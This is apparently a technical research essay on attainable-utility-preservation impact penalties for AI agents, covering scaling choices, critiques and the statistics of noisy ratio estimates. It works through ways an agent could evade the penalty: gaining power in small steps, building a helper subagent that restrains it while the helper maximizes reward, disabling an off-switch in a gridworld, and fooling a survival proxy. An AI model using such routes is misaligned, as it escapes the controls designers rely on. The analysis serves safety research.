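The agent pays this once. If each later step has a side effect with raw penalty p, its cost falls from λp/D₀ to λp/(kD₀), which saves

λp(k − 1)/(kD₀)

per step. Dividing the cost by the saving gives the number of steps needed to break even:

kD₀/p

Suppose a supplier offers to install a second lathe in the robot's room, and the offer lapses if the robot does nothing. The attainable utility is 10 without the second lathe and 20 with it, so accepting incurs a penalty of λ. If the robot's work causes a raw penalty of 2 on every step, accepting reduces the scaled penalty per step from 0.2λ to 0.1λ. After 10 steps, the total reduction equals the penalty for accepting.

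This count gives future savings their full value, whereas the agent discounts them. A saving that begins on the next step and continues forever is worth γ/(1 − γ) times its size, so growth pays only if

kD₀/p < γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 9, and the second lathe isn't worth accepting just to reduce later penalties. Growing by half would be, since it incurs a penalty of 0.5λ and reduces later penalties by a discounted total of 0.6λ. At γ = 0.996 the right-hand side is 249. With the same D₀ and p, the reduction from doubling offsets its initial penalty after 11 steps, and the single expansion with the largest net benefit is about sevenfold. The designer therefore faces a conflict, because the high discount factor that worked best in the gridworlds also strengthens the incentive to enlarge the scale.

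The reduction in the penalty is proportional to p, so an agent that causes no side effects gains nothing by lowering the scaling. The incentive to lower it is strongest for agents that expect to cause the most side effects.

The result also depends on p staying fixed while D grows. A second lathe leaves the damage to the first one unchanged, at 2, so the robot benefits. If the robot instead doubled the speed of its only lathe, a knock that slowed the lathe by a fifth of its full speed would have a raw penalty of 4 against a scale of 20, and the scaled penalty would still be 0.2. Turner expected the unit to change with the impacts it scales, which is correct for the faster lathe but not for the second one. Agents are likely to meet both cases, since they can acquire things unrelated to what they damage.

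The 2019 design has no equivalent of the ban on raising the unit. Under a level scale, such a ban would forbid every gain in total ability, including those the task requires. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests another check, a penalty of 1.01 on any action that doesn't leave the agent better able to achieve its goal than doing nothing would. This penalty wouldn't reliably stop an agent from enlarging a level scale, because the new tools and resources that enlarge it often help with the goal too.

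### The same change at several prices

The cost λ(k − 1) applies to growth in a single step. If the agent grows in stages, each stage raises the denominator for the next one. Suppose it increases its attainable utility 1,024-fold. In one step this costs 1,023λ. Ten doublings give the same final result, but each one adds an amount equal to the current scale and costs λ, so together they cost 10λ. As the steps become smaller, the sum approaches

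λ ∫ dD/D = λ ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9λ

For losses, by contrast, splitting the change into smaller steps increases the total penalty. Destroying all but 1/1,024 of the attainable utility at once incurs a penalty of just under λ. Halving it ten times incurs a penalty of 0.5λ each time, for a total of 5λ.

| Change in attainable utility | One step | Ten equal ratios | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times larger | 1,023λ | 10λ | 6.9λ |
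| 1,024 times smaller | λ | 5λ | 6.9λ |

The differences come entirely from the division. With a constant scale, a steady rise or fall incurs the same total penalty however many steps it takes, because the changes at each step add up to the whole change. A penalty on the change in the logarithm of attainable utility would also have this property. With a level scale, the agent gets the smallest penalty for acquiring abilities gradually and destroying them suddenly. Both incentives are bad in a safety measure, since people have trouble noticing slow accumulation and stopping sudden destruction.

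Gradual growth also makes a larger final scale worthwhile. At γ = 0.996, with D₀ = 10 and p = 2, the best expansion was sevenfold when the agent had to make it in one step. If the agent can expand the scale in very small steps, the best final size is about fifty times the original, ignoring the time the growth takes.

The penalties for growing in one step or by ten doublings hold only if doing nothing gives up the opportunity, as it does when the supplier's offer lapses. If the offer stays open, the robot can do nothing now and accept on the next step, so Q*(s,∅) is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Accepting at once gives 20. The raw penalty for accepting is then 1 instead of 10, and the scaled penalty is about 0.05λ instead of λ. Simulating several steps of inaction changes this only if the offer lapses during the simulation.

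The open offer lowers the scaled penalty for damage even before the robot accepts it. Attainable utility includes whatever the robot could get by accepting, so the scale is already 19. Knocking the first lathe still has a raw penalty of 2, but its scaled penalty has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.11 without the robot acquiring anything or acting to enlarge the scale.

The opportunity for each of the ten doublings must also be unexpected. If the agent knew that a second doubling would follow the first, its attainable utility after the first would already include most of the second. When the agent can foresee a large gain and the opportunity remains open, the scale rises gradually as the agent approaches it, by a factor of at most 1/γ per step. Suppose a distant prize would increase attainable utility 1,024-fold, and the steps on the way yield no auxiliary reward. At γ = 0.9 the approach takes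 66 steps, each with a penalty of 0.11λ, for a total of about 7.3λ. The penalty for the same gain would be 1,023λ if it came from a single unexpected opportunity that was about to expire.

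## Dividing by the gap between the best action and doing nothing

With a level scale, the more an agent can achieve, the smaller its penalty for the next side effect. In 2020, Turner tried to remove this weakness for very capable agents by designing a scale that would make sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't manipulate to shrink its penalty. This gap scale, V*(s) − Q*(s,∅), is the value the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

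By then Turner had also narrowed the aim from preventing side effects in general to preventing agents from gaining power over people. The reason was Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents reasons to seek power. If the conjecture is right, an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe, so the penalty needn't cover every kind of damage.

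### From equation 1 to equation 5

Turner reached the gap scale through a series of five equations. Each subtracts a different penalty from the primary reward R(s,a). Equation 1 is ordinary AUP with one auxiliary reward and a level scale:

(1) λ |Q*_aux(s,a) − Q*_aux(s,∅)| / Q*_aux(s,∅)

Turner considered survival as the auxiliary reward, worth 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. Survival is a fair proxy for power, since gathering resources and escaping shutdown both increase it. But Turner imagined how a clever agent could game the proxy. It would build a machine that watches it and holds it to its original survival prospects whenever it seems to be pursuing survival. The agent's measured ability to survive would then never change, however much power it gained for other purposes.

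Equation 2 therefore replaces the auxiliary reward with the agent's own primary reward, so that Q* and V* now refer to R:

(2) λ |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

Turner argued that agents seek power to earn more of their own reward, so penalizing an agent for becoming better able to earn that reward should remove the motive. The penalty measures the same quantity that the agent seeks power to increase, so the agent can't increase it without being penalized.

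However, Q*(s,a) includes the reward that the action earns immediately, so equation 2 penalizes the agent for doing its job. Equation 3 leaves out immediate reward and compares only the states that the agent reaches. Let Diff(s,a) be the expected V* of the next state after action a, minus the expected V* of the next state after a no-op. The penalty becomes

(3) λ |Diff(s,a)| / Q*(s,∅)

The agent can now collect any amount of immediate reward, as long as its prospects stay the same. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if an agent that cared solely about its next reward would be safe.

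Equation 4 brings in the gap scale:

(4) λ |Diff(s,a)| / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

Turner gave two reasons for the change. First, equal increases in attainable utility may not be equal increases in power. If the most an agent could earn is 1, it might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power from people. Second, a superintelligent agent locked in a box might still expect to earn nearly the maximum, because it would expect to get out. Its attainable utility would hardly change unless someone switched it off, and a small change divided by a large level gives almost no penalty. If the gap is zero because doing nothing is optimal, Turner has the agent do nothing.

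Finally, equation 5 counts only increases:

(5) λ max(Diff(s,a), 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

Cautious plans often depart from the best plan for R or use up opportunities, and both lower the agent's attainable utility. Turner didn't want to discourage either.

To illustrate the changes, suppose the workshop robot earns 1 for each part it sells and could sell one on every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. On this step only, it could instead fit a better tool and earn 1.2 per step afterwards, or sell its spare stock for 1.5 and earn 0.9 per step afterwards. Fitting the tool is best, with a value of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap is 1.8. The table gives the penalties before they are multiplied by λ.

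| Action | Reward now | Value of next state | Eq. 2 | Eq. 3 | Eq. 4 | Eq. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a part | 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit the tool | 0 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Sell the spare stock | 1.5 | 9 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |

### What the fraction does

An action's advantage over doing nothing has an immediate part and a future part. If ΔR(s,a) is the extra reward that the action earns immediately, then

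Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅) = ΔR(s,a) + γ Diff(s,a)

For the best action, the left-hand side is the gap itself. The fraction in equation 5 is therefore

Diff / (ΔR + γ Diff)

whenever the best action improves the agent's prospects. If that action earns nothing extra immediately, ΔR is zero and the fraction is 1/γ, whatever the size of Diff. Suppose the robot has nothing to sell on this step, so that fitting a tool is the best thing it can do. The penalty is 1.11λ for a tool that raises the value of the next state by 0.02, and it is also 1.11λ for one that raises it by 2,000.

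Turner saw dividing by this gap as an advantage for delayed effects, which are understated when an action is compared with a single no-op. If an agent is due to be switched off in five minutes, preventing the shutdown now has an unscaled penalty close to zero. The gap is also close to zero, so dividing by it keeps the scaled penalty from vanishing.

For any other action, Q*(s,a) can't exceed V*(s), so ΔR + γ Diff is at most the gap G. Rearranging gives

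Diff / G ≤ (1 − ΔR/G) / γ

An action that earns at least as much immediate reward as doing nothing thus has a fraction of at most 1/γ, or 1.004 at γ = 0.996. Turner wrote that the penalty is generally at most λ, which is nearly right for these actions but wrong for actions that sacrifice immediate reward. Suppose the robot, still with nothing to sell, pays 1 for a tool that raises the value of the next state by 2. The gap is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the fraction is 2.5. At a price of 1.7, the gap is 0.1 and the fraction is 20, and the fraction grows without limit as the price approaches 1.8. The largest penalties therefore fall on investments that are barely worth making. Small gaps also magnify errors in the agent's estimates, which the next section discusses.

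The fraction is independent of units, as required. Its numerator and denominator are differences between values of R, so replacing R with cR + b leaves it unchanged, although λ must still match the units of R. But potential shaping can remove the penalty. If the designer shapes the reward with a potential equal to V*(s) in every state, the best policy for R stays the same, but the attainable utility of the shaped reward is zero everywhere. Diff and the penalty are then zero for every action. Equations 3 to 5 depend on a distinction between reward now and power later, and the designer can change where that distinction falls just by writing the reward differently.

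### The Correction test

Turner tried equation 5 in the Correction gridworld. With a level scale, the model-free agent had disabled its off-switch and reached the goal whenever λ was 1 or less. With equation 5, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Turner noted that the agent was no longer penalized for reaching the goal, only for following the best policy for R on the way there.

The value 0.125 seems to follow from the formula. No step before the goal earns a reward, so each step along the best route has a penalty of λ/γ. If there are eight such steps and we ignore discounting, a goal worth 1 yields a total of about 1 − 8λ, which is zero when λ = 0.125.

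Disabling the switch incurs the same λ/γ as any other step on that route. An agent with an equally distant goal and no off-switch in its way would give up at the same λ. The lower threshold is therefore weak evidence that equation 5 discourages resistance to shutdown in particular, rather than work towards any distant goal. Turner called the test a sanity check and left open whether the equation would produce suitably mild behavior in richer environments.

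### When the best action is very good

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Turner's proposal, objected that if the best available action is extremely good, the gap is large and the agent incurs only a small penalty for other actions that increase its future reward. The agent then has a reason to concentrate its gains in power into particular steps.

Suppose a customer offers the robot a contract that pays 100 immediately and includes a machine that raises the value of the next state by 1. The offer lapses if the robot does nothing. ΔR is 100 and Diff is 1, so with γ = 0.9 the gap is 100.9 and the penalty for accepting is about λ/101. If the contract included only the machine, the penalty would be 1.11λ, more than a hundred times as much.

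A large reward widens the gap this much only if the robot would lose it by doing nothing. Suppose the robot can have the machine only on this step, but can collect the 100 whenever it likes. Doing nothing now delays the 100 by one step, which reduces its value by 100(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996 the reduction is 0.4, less than the machine is worth, so the 100 doesn't widen the gap. At γ = 0.9 the reduction is 10, and the penalty for taking the machine falls to 0.1λ. But the robot would earn about 9 less by taking the machine first than by collecting the money, which has no penalty, so it has no reason to take the machine first.

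A contract that includes both the money and the machine and stays open avoids the penalty in a different way. After a no-op, the robot can still earn the 100, but after signing it has already been paid, so signing counts as a fall in attainable utility. If the robot has no other source of reward, equation 4 penalizes this fall by 9.9λ. Equation 5 ignores falls, so under equation 5 the robot gets the machine with no penalty.

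Turner replied that huge rewards might not arise, because designers can bound the reward between 0 and 1. Bounding works well against Steiner's discount when the power comes with an immediate reward, since ΔR can be at most 1. At γ = 0.9, the fraction for a gain of 1 can fall only from 1.11 to 0.53, and the fraction for a gain of 10 can fall only to 1. The fraction for a gain of 0.01 can still fall by a factor of a hundred, but such gains are small.

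Steiner also described an agent that sacrifices future value, for example by giving up the chance to colonize distant galaxies to gain total control of the Milky Way. Bounding the reward on each step doesn't prevent this, because many small rewards can add up to a large future value. At γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 per step is worth 250 in total.

Suppose an agent can take only one of two opportunities, the galaxies or the Milky Way, and both are about to lapse. Neither gives any immediate reward. The galaxies would raise the value of its next state by 100 and the Milky Way by 10. The gap is 99.6, so the penalty for taking the Milky Way is about 0.1λ, a tenth of what it would be if the galaxies didn't exist. Suppose also that exploiting the galaxies takes 150 further steps, each with a penalty of λ/γ. At λ = 1 those penalties have a discounted total of about 113, so the agent would never choose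 the galaxies. The galaxies still widen the gap, and so reduce the penalty for taking the Milky Way, because V*(s) is the value that an agent *without* a penalty could attain.

The gap scale favors concentrating growth in one step even when no such opportunity exists. If ten steps each raise the value of the next state by 1, and each is the best action at the time and earns nothing immediately, the total penalty at γ = 0.9 is about 11λ before discounting. One step that raises it by 10 has a penalty of only 1.11λ. This reverses the result under a level scale, where gradual growth had the lower penalty. An action that already incurs λ/γ can also become more powerful without increasing its penalty.

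This is a problem for Turner's proposal to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Turner showed that this procedure avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans have a sufficiently larger penalty than the most impactful plan the designer would accept, and suggested a factor of ten. But when penalties are close to λ/γ per step, the total depends mostly on the number of penalized steps. If an acceptable plan has 20 such steps, a catastrophic plan would need about 200 for its penalty to be ten times as large. Some catastrophes might take that many steps, but a more capable agent could often cause them in fewer.

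### Helpers that restrain their builder

Another objection concerns the no-op that every version of AUP uses for comparison. A reader named Ofer raised it first, and Stuart Armstrong developed it. In their scenario, the agent builds a helper, which Armstrong calls a subagent, that pursues the same reward and restrains the original agent.

Suppose the workshop robot has built such a helper and can no longer affect anything. All its actions now have the same value, so doing nothing is optimal. Diff and the gap are both zero, which makes the fraction 0/0. Under Turner's rule for a zero gap, the robot does nothing, which never has a penalty. The robot stands still forever with a penalty of zero, while the helper maximizes R without any penalty.

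The robot must also avoid penalties while it builds the helper. Armstrong's solution is to make the helper's behavior depend on when the robot finishes it. If the robot finishes on schedule, the helper restrains it for one turn and then starts to maximize R. If the robot pauses and finishes a turn late, the helper starts to maximize R immediately. The helper starts maximizing R at the same time in both cases, so building and pausing have the same expected reward.

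With a gap scale, if building and pausing are tied as the best options, the gap is zero and Turner's rule makes the robot pause. If building is even slightly better, its fraction is 1/γ. The trick works when some third action is slightly better than both, because the gap is then above zero while Diff for building is still zero. Armstrong's assumption that building the helper is close to optimal allows for this. Even if the trick fails, 20 steps of building would usually incur a total penalty of about 20λ, after which the penalty never applies again.

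Turner had expected the use of the agent's own reward to rule out such schemes. The penalized reward is never higher than R, so the agent can't attain more penalized reward than it could attain of R. Turner argued that a helper could cancel the penalty only by keeping its builder from getting better at earning R, and asked why the agent would build one. A commenter answered that the helper only has to make all of its builder's actions equivalent, and can then pursue R without restraint. This can work without raising the limit on how much reward the agent could attain. Armstrong pointed out that a capable agent's potential power is huge from the start, because it includes everything the agent could achieve with its best strategy. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning that potential into actual power.

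Armstrong's 2020 essay *Appendix*, on how a subagent could get powerful, works out concrete cases for AUP with auxiliary rewards. In it, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so moving closer to a teleporter incurs a penalty. If the robot is alone, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. If it has spare parts, it builds a helper instead. The helper enters a teleporter and presses the blue button, and the penalty stays at zero because the builder is still two moves away. If the designer penalizes only increases, as in equation 5, the helper can take its builder apart.

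The problem can arise without helpers. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) attributes it to defining the penalty by what the agent could do in future, which lets the agent escape the penalty by restricting its own future actions. In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot incurs a penalty for coming close to a button because it could then press the button. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past without a penalty. A rolling boulder could also do a helper's work, and nobody could say what the boulder would have done with a different goal.

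Armstrong also compared penalties on gaining ability with penalties on losing it, using the baseline in which the agent never acts. Helpers let an agent gain more ability than the penalty was meant to allow, but didn't let it lose more. Equation 5 drops the penalty on losses, which held up better. Restoring it wouldn't be enough, because with a stepwise no-op both penalties disappear once the builder does nothing.

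Turner largely agreed with Armstrong about the problem but initially expected a better design to solve it, as better designs had solved earlier ones. Armstrong replied that people had also repeatedly found ways to break impact measures. Turner had suggested replacing the no-op with a randomly chosen action. One reader thought this might force the agent either to accept a large penalty or to give its helper random orders, but then noticed that the agent could arrange for most of its possible actions to tell the helper to maximize R. Turner later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution.

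### Whether an agent's own reward measures its power

Measuring power by the agent's own reward has some theoretical support. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Turner and colleagues' theorems on power start from a definition in which an agent's power is V*(s) if its reward is known, and the average of V*(s) over the possible rewards if the reward is uncertain. Equations 2 to 5 use the version for a known reward, while AUP with random auxiliary rewards is closer to the average. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that, roughly, the ordinary AUP penalty is at least the expected absolute difference in average power between the action and the no-op.

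Rohin Shah thought that most of AUP's benefit came from the auxiliary rewards. An agent isn't following the best policy for those rewards, so its ability to earn them changes as it acts, and these changes are a good sign of power. Without the auxiliary rewards, in Shah's view, the agent is in effect told to optimize R but not in the long term. Shah considered this closer to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilization (choosing at random among the better actions), either of which would be simpler.

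Shah supported this with a calculation. Suppose the environment is deterministic, R depends only on the current state, and some action always beats doing nothing. Then ΔR is always zero, and an agent that follows the best policy incurs a penalty of λ/γ on every step. Shah added up these penalties, got an infinite total, and concluded that the agent could never switch to the best policy for good, whatever the task. But Shah discounted only the rewards, not the penalties. With both discounted, the total penalty is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 251λ at γ = 0.996. The agent will therefore follow the best policy if that policy's average reward per step exceeds that of doing nothing by more than about λ. This conclusion is weaker, but Shah's main complaint still holds, because the penalty is the same whether or not the best policy involves gaining power.

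Replacing the gap with a constant doesn't fix the equation. Shah showed that if the no-op also leaves the state unchanged, a constant scale gives the same result as penalizing the agent in each state in proportion to V*(s). That penalty would make the agent avoid states because they are good.

Turner defended the intuition with the example of a factory manager who must make as many paperclips as possible this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still suspected the example had a usable idea behind it.

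Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the relative reachability work, pointed out that an agent's reward usually differs from what people want, since otherwise it wouldn't need a penalty. Preserving the agent's ability to earn its own reward therefore needn't preserve anything people value. Krakovna imagined an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. If a pandemic wouldn't help the system design viruses, equation 5 doesn't penalize it for causing one, but does penalize it for reading biology textbooks. Krakovna also doubted that catastrophes require an agent to seek power, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could happen without anyone taking over the world.

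Turner agreed that the equation would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects, which it wasn't designed to do. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found evidence for this in SafeLife when they used the primary reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as one with no penalty, because changes in its ability to earn its own reward weren't correlated with side effects.

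Krakovna expected that, depending on λ, an agent using equation 5 would either do nothing or just maximize R. The Correction result doesn't rule this out, because the agent in Correction either disabled the switch and finished or did neither. Krakovna proposed an environment in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should produce the first behavior at some value of λ, instead of switching directly between the other two as λ changes.

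### Tasks that take more than one step

Several readers complained that equation 5 penalizes ordinary work. One described a paperclip maker that can only start moving its arm towards the wire on its next step. The movement earns no immediate reward but brings the agent closer to making paperclips, so it is penalized. The designer could reward the movement, but would have to know in advance which movements are useful, and the agent would then have little chance of finding a method the designer hadn't thought of.

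Another reader compared an action that gives a reward of 1 on every step with a sequence that gives a larger total reward, all of it on the last step. Suppose the sequence takes five steps, gives a reward of 8 and returns the agent to where it started, and a no-op leaves the agent where it is. With little discounting, each of the first four steps has a penalty of about λ and the last has none. The sequence therefore yields 8 − 4λ, while repeating the simple action yields 5 with no penalty. The agent chooses the sequence only if λ is below 0.75, even if the sequence involves no resources or influence that would matter to anyone else. With random auxiliary rewards, the same sequence would have little penalty unless it changed what else the agent could do.

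Turner first pointed out that an agent that maximizes discounted reward will take steps that earn nothing now if they lead to enough reward later. That is correct, but it only means that the agent works when the eventual reward exceeds the accumulated penalties. About a year after proposing equation 5, Turner conceded that it penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective and that the critics were broadly right. By then Turner thought that penalizing an agent's gains in ability to earn its own reward was worse than penalizing its average gain across many rewards, but still thought there might be a good way to do the former.

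Later accounts of AUP return to auxiliary rewards. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) presents AUP with a set of auxiliary rewards and a level scale. It uses absolute values in the denominator so that negative values can't cancel positive ones. Turner's thesis also uses auxiliary rewards in its main definition, and it doesn't list equation 5 among its open questions.

The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* does test a penalty on average gains. It compares ordinary AUP with a version that removes the absolute value, so that losses in one auxiliary reward offset gains in another. The agent acts for a while before learning its real objective, and its score depends on how well it can then pursue that objective. Both versions used 20 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.01, and neither divided the penalty by anything that varied with the state. They produced the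 same behavior before the agent learned its objective, and therefore the same scores.

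## Near-zero denominators and noisy estimates

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know its attainable utilities exactly, so when it divides the penalty by the scale, it divides one estimate by another. Turner and colleagues' model-free agent computed both from the auxiliary values it had learned so far.

If the agent overestimates the raw penalty as often as it underestimates it, the errors cancel on average, but similar errors in the scale don't cancel because the penalty is divided by it. Suppose the true scale is 10 and the agent estimates it as 5 or 15 equally often. Damage with a raw penalty of 2 then has a scaled penalty of 0.4 or 0.13, which averages 0.27 instead of 0.2.

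### How much bias division adds

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they estimate a ratio from a sample, such as fruit produced per unit of land. The lecture notes by Shalabh, in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, derive the size of the bias. Write the estimated scale as D(1 + e), where e is the relative error and averages zero. Then

1/(D(1 + e)) = (1/D)(1 − e + e² − …)

The e term averages zero, but e² is never negative, so the scaled penalty is too high on average, by a fraction of roughly the squared relative error of the scale. A typical error of 10% adds about 1% to the penalty, and a typical error of 30% adds at least 9%. The expansion works only if the estimated scale stays between zero and twice its true value.

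If the errors in the penalty and the scale are correlated, the proportional bias is approximately

C_D² − ρ C_P C_D

where C_D and C_P are the relative standard errors of the scale and the penalty, and ρ is the correlation between them. The second term matters for AUP because the value of the no-op appears in both. In the workshop, let the robot know that damaging the lathe leaves an attainable utility of 8, but estimate the no-op's value of 10 with a standard error of 1. C_D is 0.1, C_P is 0.5 and ρ is 1, so the bias is 0.01 − 0.05, and the penalty is about 4% too low. For an action that raises attainable utility to 12, ρ is −1 and the penalty is about 6% too high. Noise in the no-op's value thus makes a level scale slightly too lenient about losses and too strict about gains.

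Shalabh also shows that the bias is at most C_D times the standard error of the ratio, so statisticians usually ignore it when C_D is below 0.1. *A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator* (Mussa, 1999) describes an exception. If a survey adds up ratio estimates from many small groups and the biases all have the same sign, the total bias grows with the number of groups, while the random error grows only with the square root of that number.

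Suppose an agent divides by a different scale in each state, and a 10% error in the scale gives each penalty a random error of 10% and a bias of 1%. Over 100 steps with independent errors, the random error in the total falls to 1%, but the bias stays at 1%. Over a longer run, the bias is larger than the random error.

Mussa reviews several corrections, including one that estimates the bias by comparing the ratio from the full sample with the ratios from each half. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, judges that corrections of this kind do little better in practice than the plain ratio. Knottnerus and Scholtus (2019), in *On a new estimator for the variance of the ratio estimator*, warn that the standard variance formulas can seriously understate the error when samples are small.

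### When the average doesn't exist

The bias formula fails when the estimated scale can reach zero. Suppose the true gap is 0.01 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 5% of the estimates fall within 0.001 of zero, which makes the scaled penalty at least ten times its proper size, with either a positive or a negative sign. About 0.5% fall within 0.0001 of zero, which makes the penalty at least a hundred times its proper size, and each further tenfold increase is only about ten times rarer.

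This pattern is general. Statisticians often cite a 1969 paper by Hinkley for the distribution of a ratio of two normal variables, but Fieller had derived it in 1932 (Hanč, Hančová and Borovský, 2024, *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio*). *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (Caginalp and Caginalp, 2018) proves that for large x the ratio's density falls only as 1/x², whatever the means and variances. The average is the sum of each value times its density, and since these products fall only as 1/x, the sum does not converge. *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables* (Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec, 2004) also concludes that the ratio has no expected value. The same happens with non-normal errors whenever the estimated scale has a positive probability density at zero and the numerator usually isn't zero there.

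If the true numerator and denominator are both zero and their estimates have independent normal errors, the ratio of the estimates follows a Cauchy distribution. Franz notes that the mean of any number of independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Averaging many scaled penalties from such a state is therefore no more informative than computing one. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately and dividing once is better, because it reduces the denominator's relative error, provided that its true value isn't zero.

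Marsaglia's *Ratios of Normal Variables* (2006) found that extreme ratios can often be ignored in practice when the denominator's mean is more than four standard deviations from zero. At five standard deviations, and assuming the denominator never falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, Marsaglia's approximation puts the average ratio 4.6% too high, compared with the 4% predicted by squaring the relative error. If the gap is 0.01 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, an agent would need to average 16 independent estimates to reach four standard deviations and 100 to reduce the relative error to 10%, but no number of estimates is enough if the gap is zero.

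### How uncertain the scaled penalty is

Fieller also devised the standard confidence interval for a ratio. Let P̂ and Ĝ be the estimated penalty and gap, with independent errors of standard deviation σ_P and σ_G. The 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

|P̂ − rĜ| ≤ 1.96 √(σ_P² + r²σ_G²)

If r were the true ratio and the estimates had no errors, the left-hand side would be zero, so the interval includes every r for which noise could plausibly explain the difference from zero. The table applies this method to an estimated raw penalty of 0.05, with both standard deviations equal to 0.01.

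| Estimated gap | Estimated ratio | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.55 to 1.8 |
| 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.82 to 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.07 to 125 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | below −5.0 or above 1.5 |

In the last row, the estimated gap is one standard deviation from zero, so its true value could have either sign. The data rule out moderate ratios but not enormous positive or large negative ones. If the estimated raw penalty were also 0.01, the confidence set would include every number. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) shows that the same sets come from drawing an ellipse of plausible values for the numerator and denominator and taking the slopes of all lines from the origin that meet it. The slopes become unbounded once the ellipse touches the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero.

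A better statistical method can't remove these infinite intervals. Franz describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always gives a finite interval can have a true confidence level far below its stated level, unless the ratio is bounded. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) discusses a related result for finite samples, in which no informative interval is possible at any confidence level without a known positive lower bound on the denominator. With such a bound, finite intervals are possible up to some confidence level. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to know or impose a minimum for the scale.

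Applying the penalty only where the gap is clearly above zero doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the true gap is 0.01, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.01, and the agent uses the penalty only if the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. Only 17% of estimates pass, and each is at least 1.96 times the true gap. Dividing by these estimates instead of the true gap cuts the penalty by about half or more.

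### When a penalty becomes a bonus

An agent that learns V* and Q* separately, for example with two neural networks, can estimate a negative gap. Such an estimate is always wrong, because the no-op is one of the available actions and so the true gap is at least zero. If the true gap is 0.01 and the estimation error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, the estimate is negative about 16% of the time.

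Turner's equation 5 counts only increases in the value of the next state, so its numerator is never negative and the sign of the fraction depends only on the gap. Suppose an action raises the value of the next state by 0.01 and the agent estimates the gap as −0.0025. The fraction is then −4, and subtracting λ times −4 adds 4λ to the reward. Raising the value ten times as much would add 40λ, so the penalty rewards the agent for gaining power, with larger rewards for larger gains.

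Gaps this small are normal when the discount factor is high. If doing nothing leaves the agent where it is and delays it by one step, Q*(s,∅) is γV*(s), and the gap is (1 − γ)V*(s). At γ = 0.996, an agent on its way to a goal worth 1 has a gap of about 0.004 in every state along the route. An estimate of that gap with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1% of the goal's value, would fall below zero 34% of the time. If the gap were two standard deviations above zero, this would happen 2.3% of the time, and at four standard deviations, about 0.003% of the time.

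Estimation errors rarely change the sign of a level scale, because they would have to outweigh the whole total, which is 3,750 for thirty auxiliary rewards worth 125 each. A reference-action scale is a sum of absolute values, so it can't be negative, but noise can make it positive when its true value is zero. Suppose the mild action changes nothing and each estimated difference has a normal error with standard deviation τ. The absolute value of each estimate then averages about 0.8τ, and thirty of them add up to about 24τ. Any other harmless action with similar errors has an estimated raw penalty of about the same size, so its scaled penalty is roughly λ, as though it had the impact of one paperclip.

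### Taking the maximum of noisy values

An agent can avoid negative gaps by using a single table of Q-values and taking the highest entry in each state as V*. The estimated gap is then the highest entry minus the no-op's entry. This can't be negative, but it is usually too large.

Suppose an agent has five equally good actions, including the no-op, and estimates each action's value with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. The true gap between the best action and the no-op is zero. The highest of the five errors averages 1.16σ and the no-op's error averages zero, so the estimated gap averages 1.16σ. The estimated gap is exactly zero only when the no-op has the highest estimate, so Turner's rule that the agent should do nothing when the gap is zero would apply in only a fifth of the cases where it should.

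In the other four fifths, the agent computes a penalty from noise. If no action earns an immediate reward, and the agent computes the change in future value from the same table, the action with the highest entry has a fraction of 1/γ, the value derived in the previous section for a truly best action. The agent therefore incurs a penalty of λ/γ for an action that makes no difference. More accurate learning doesn't remove the penalty, because reducing σ shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

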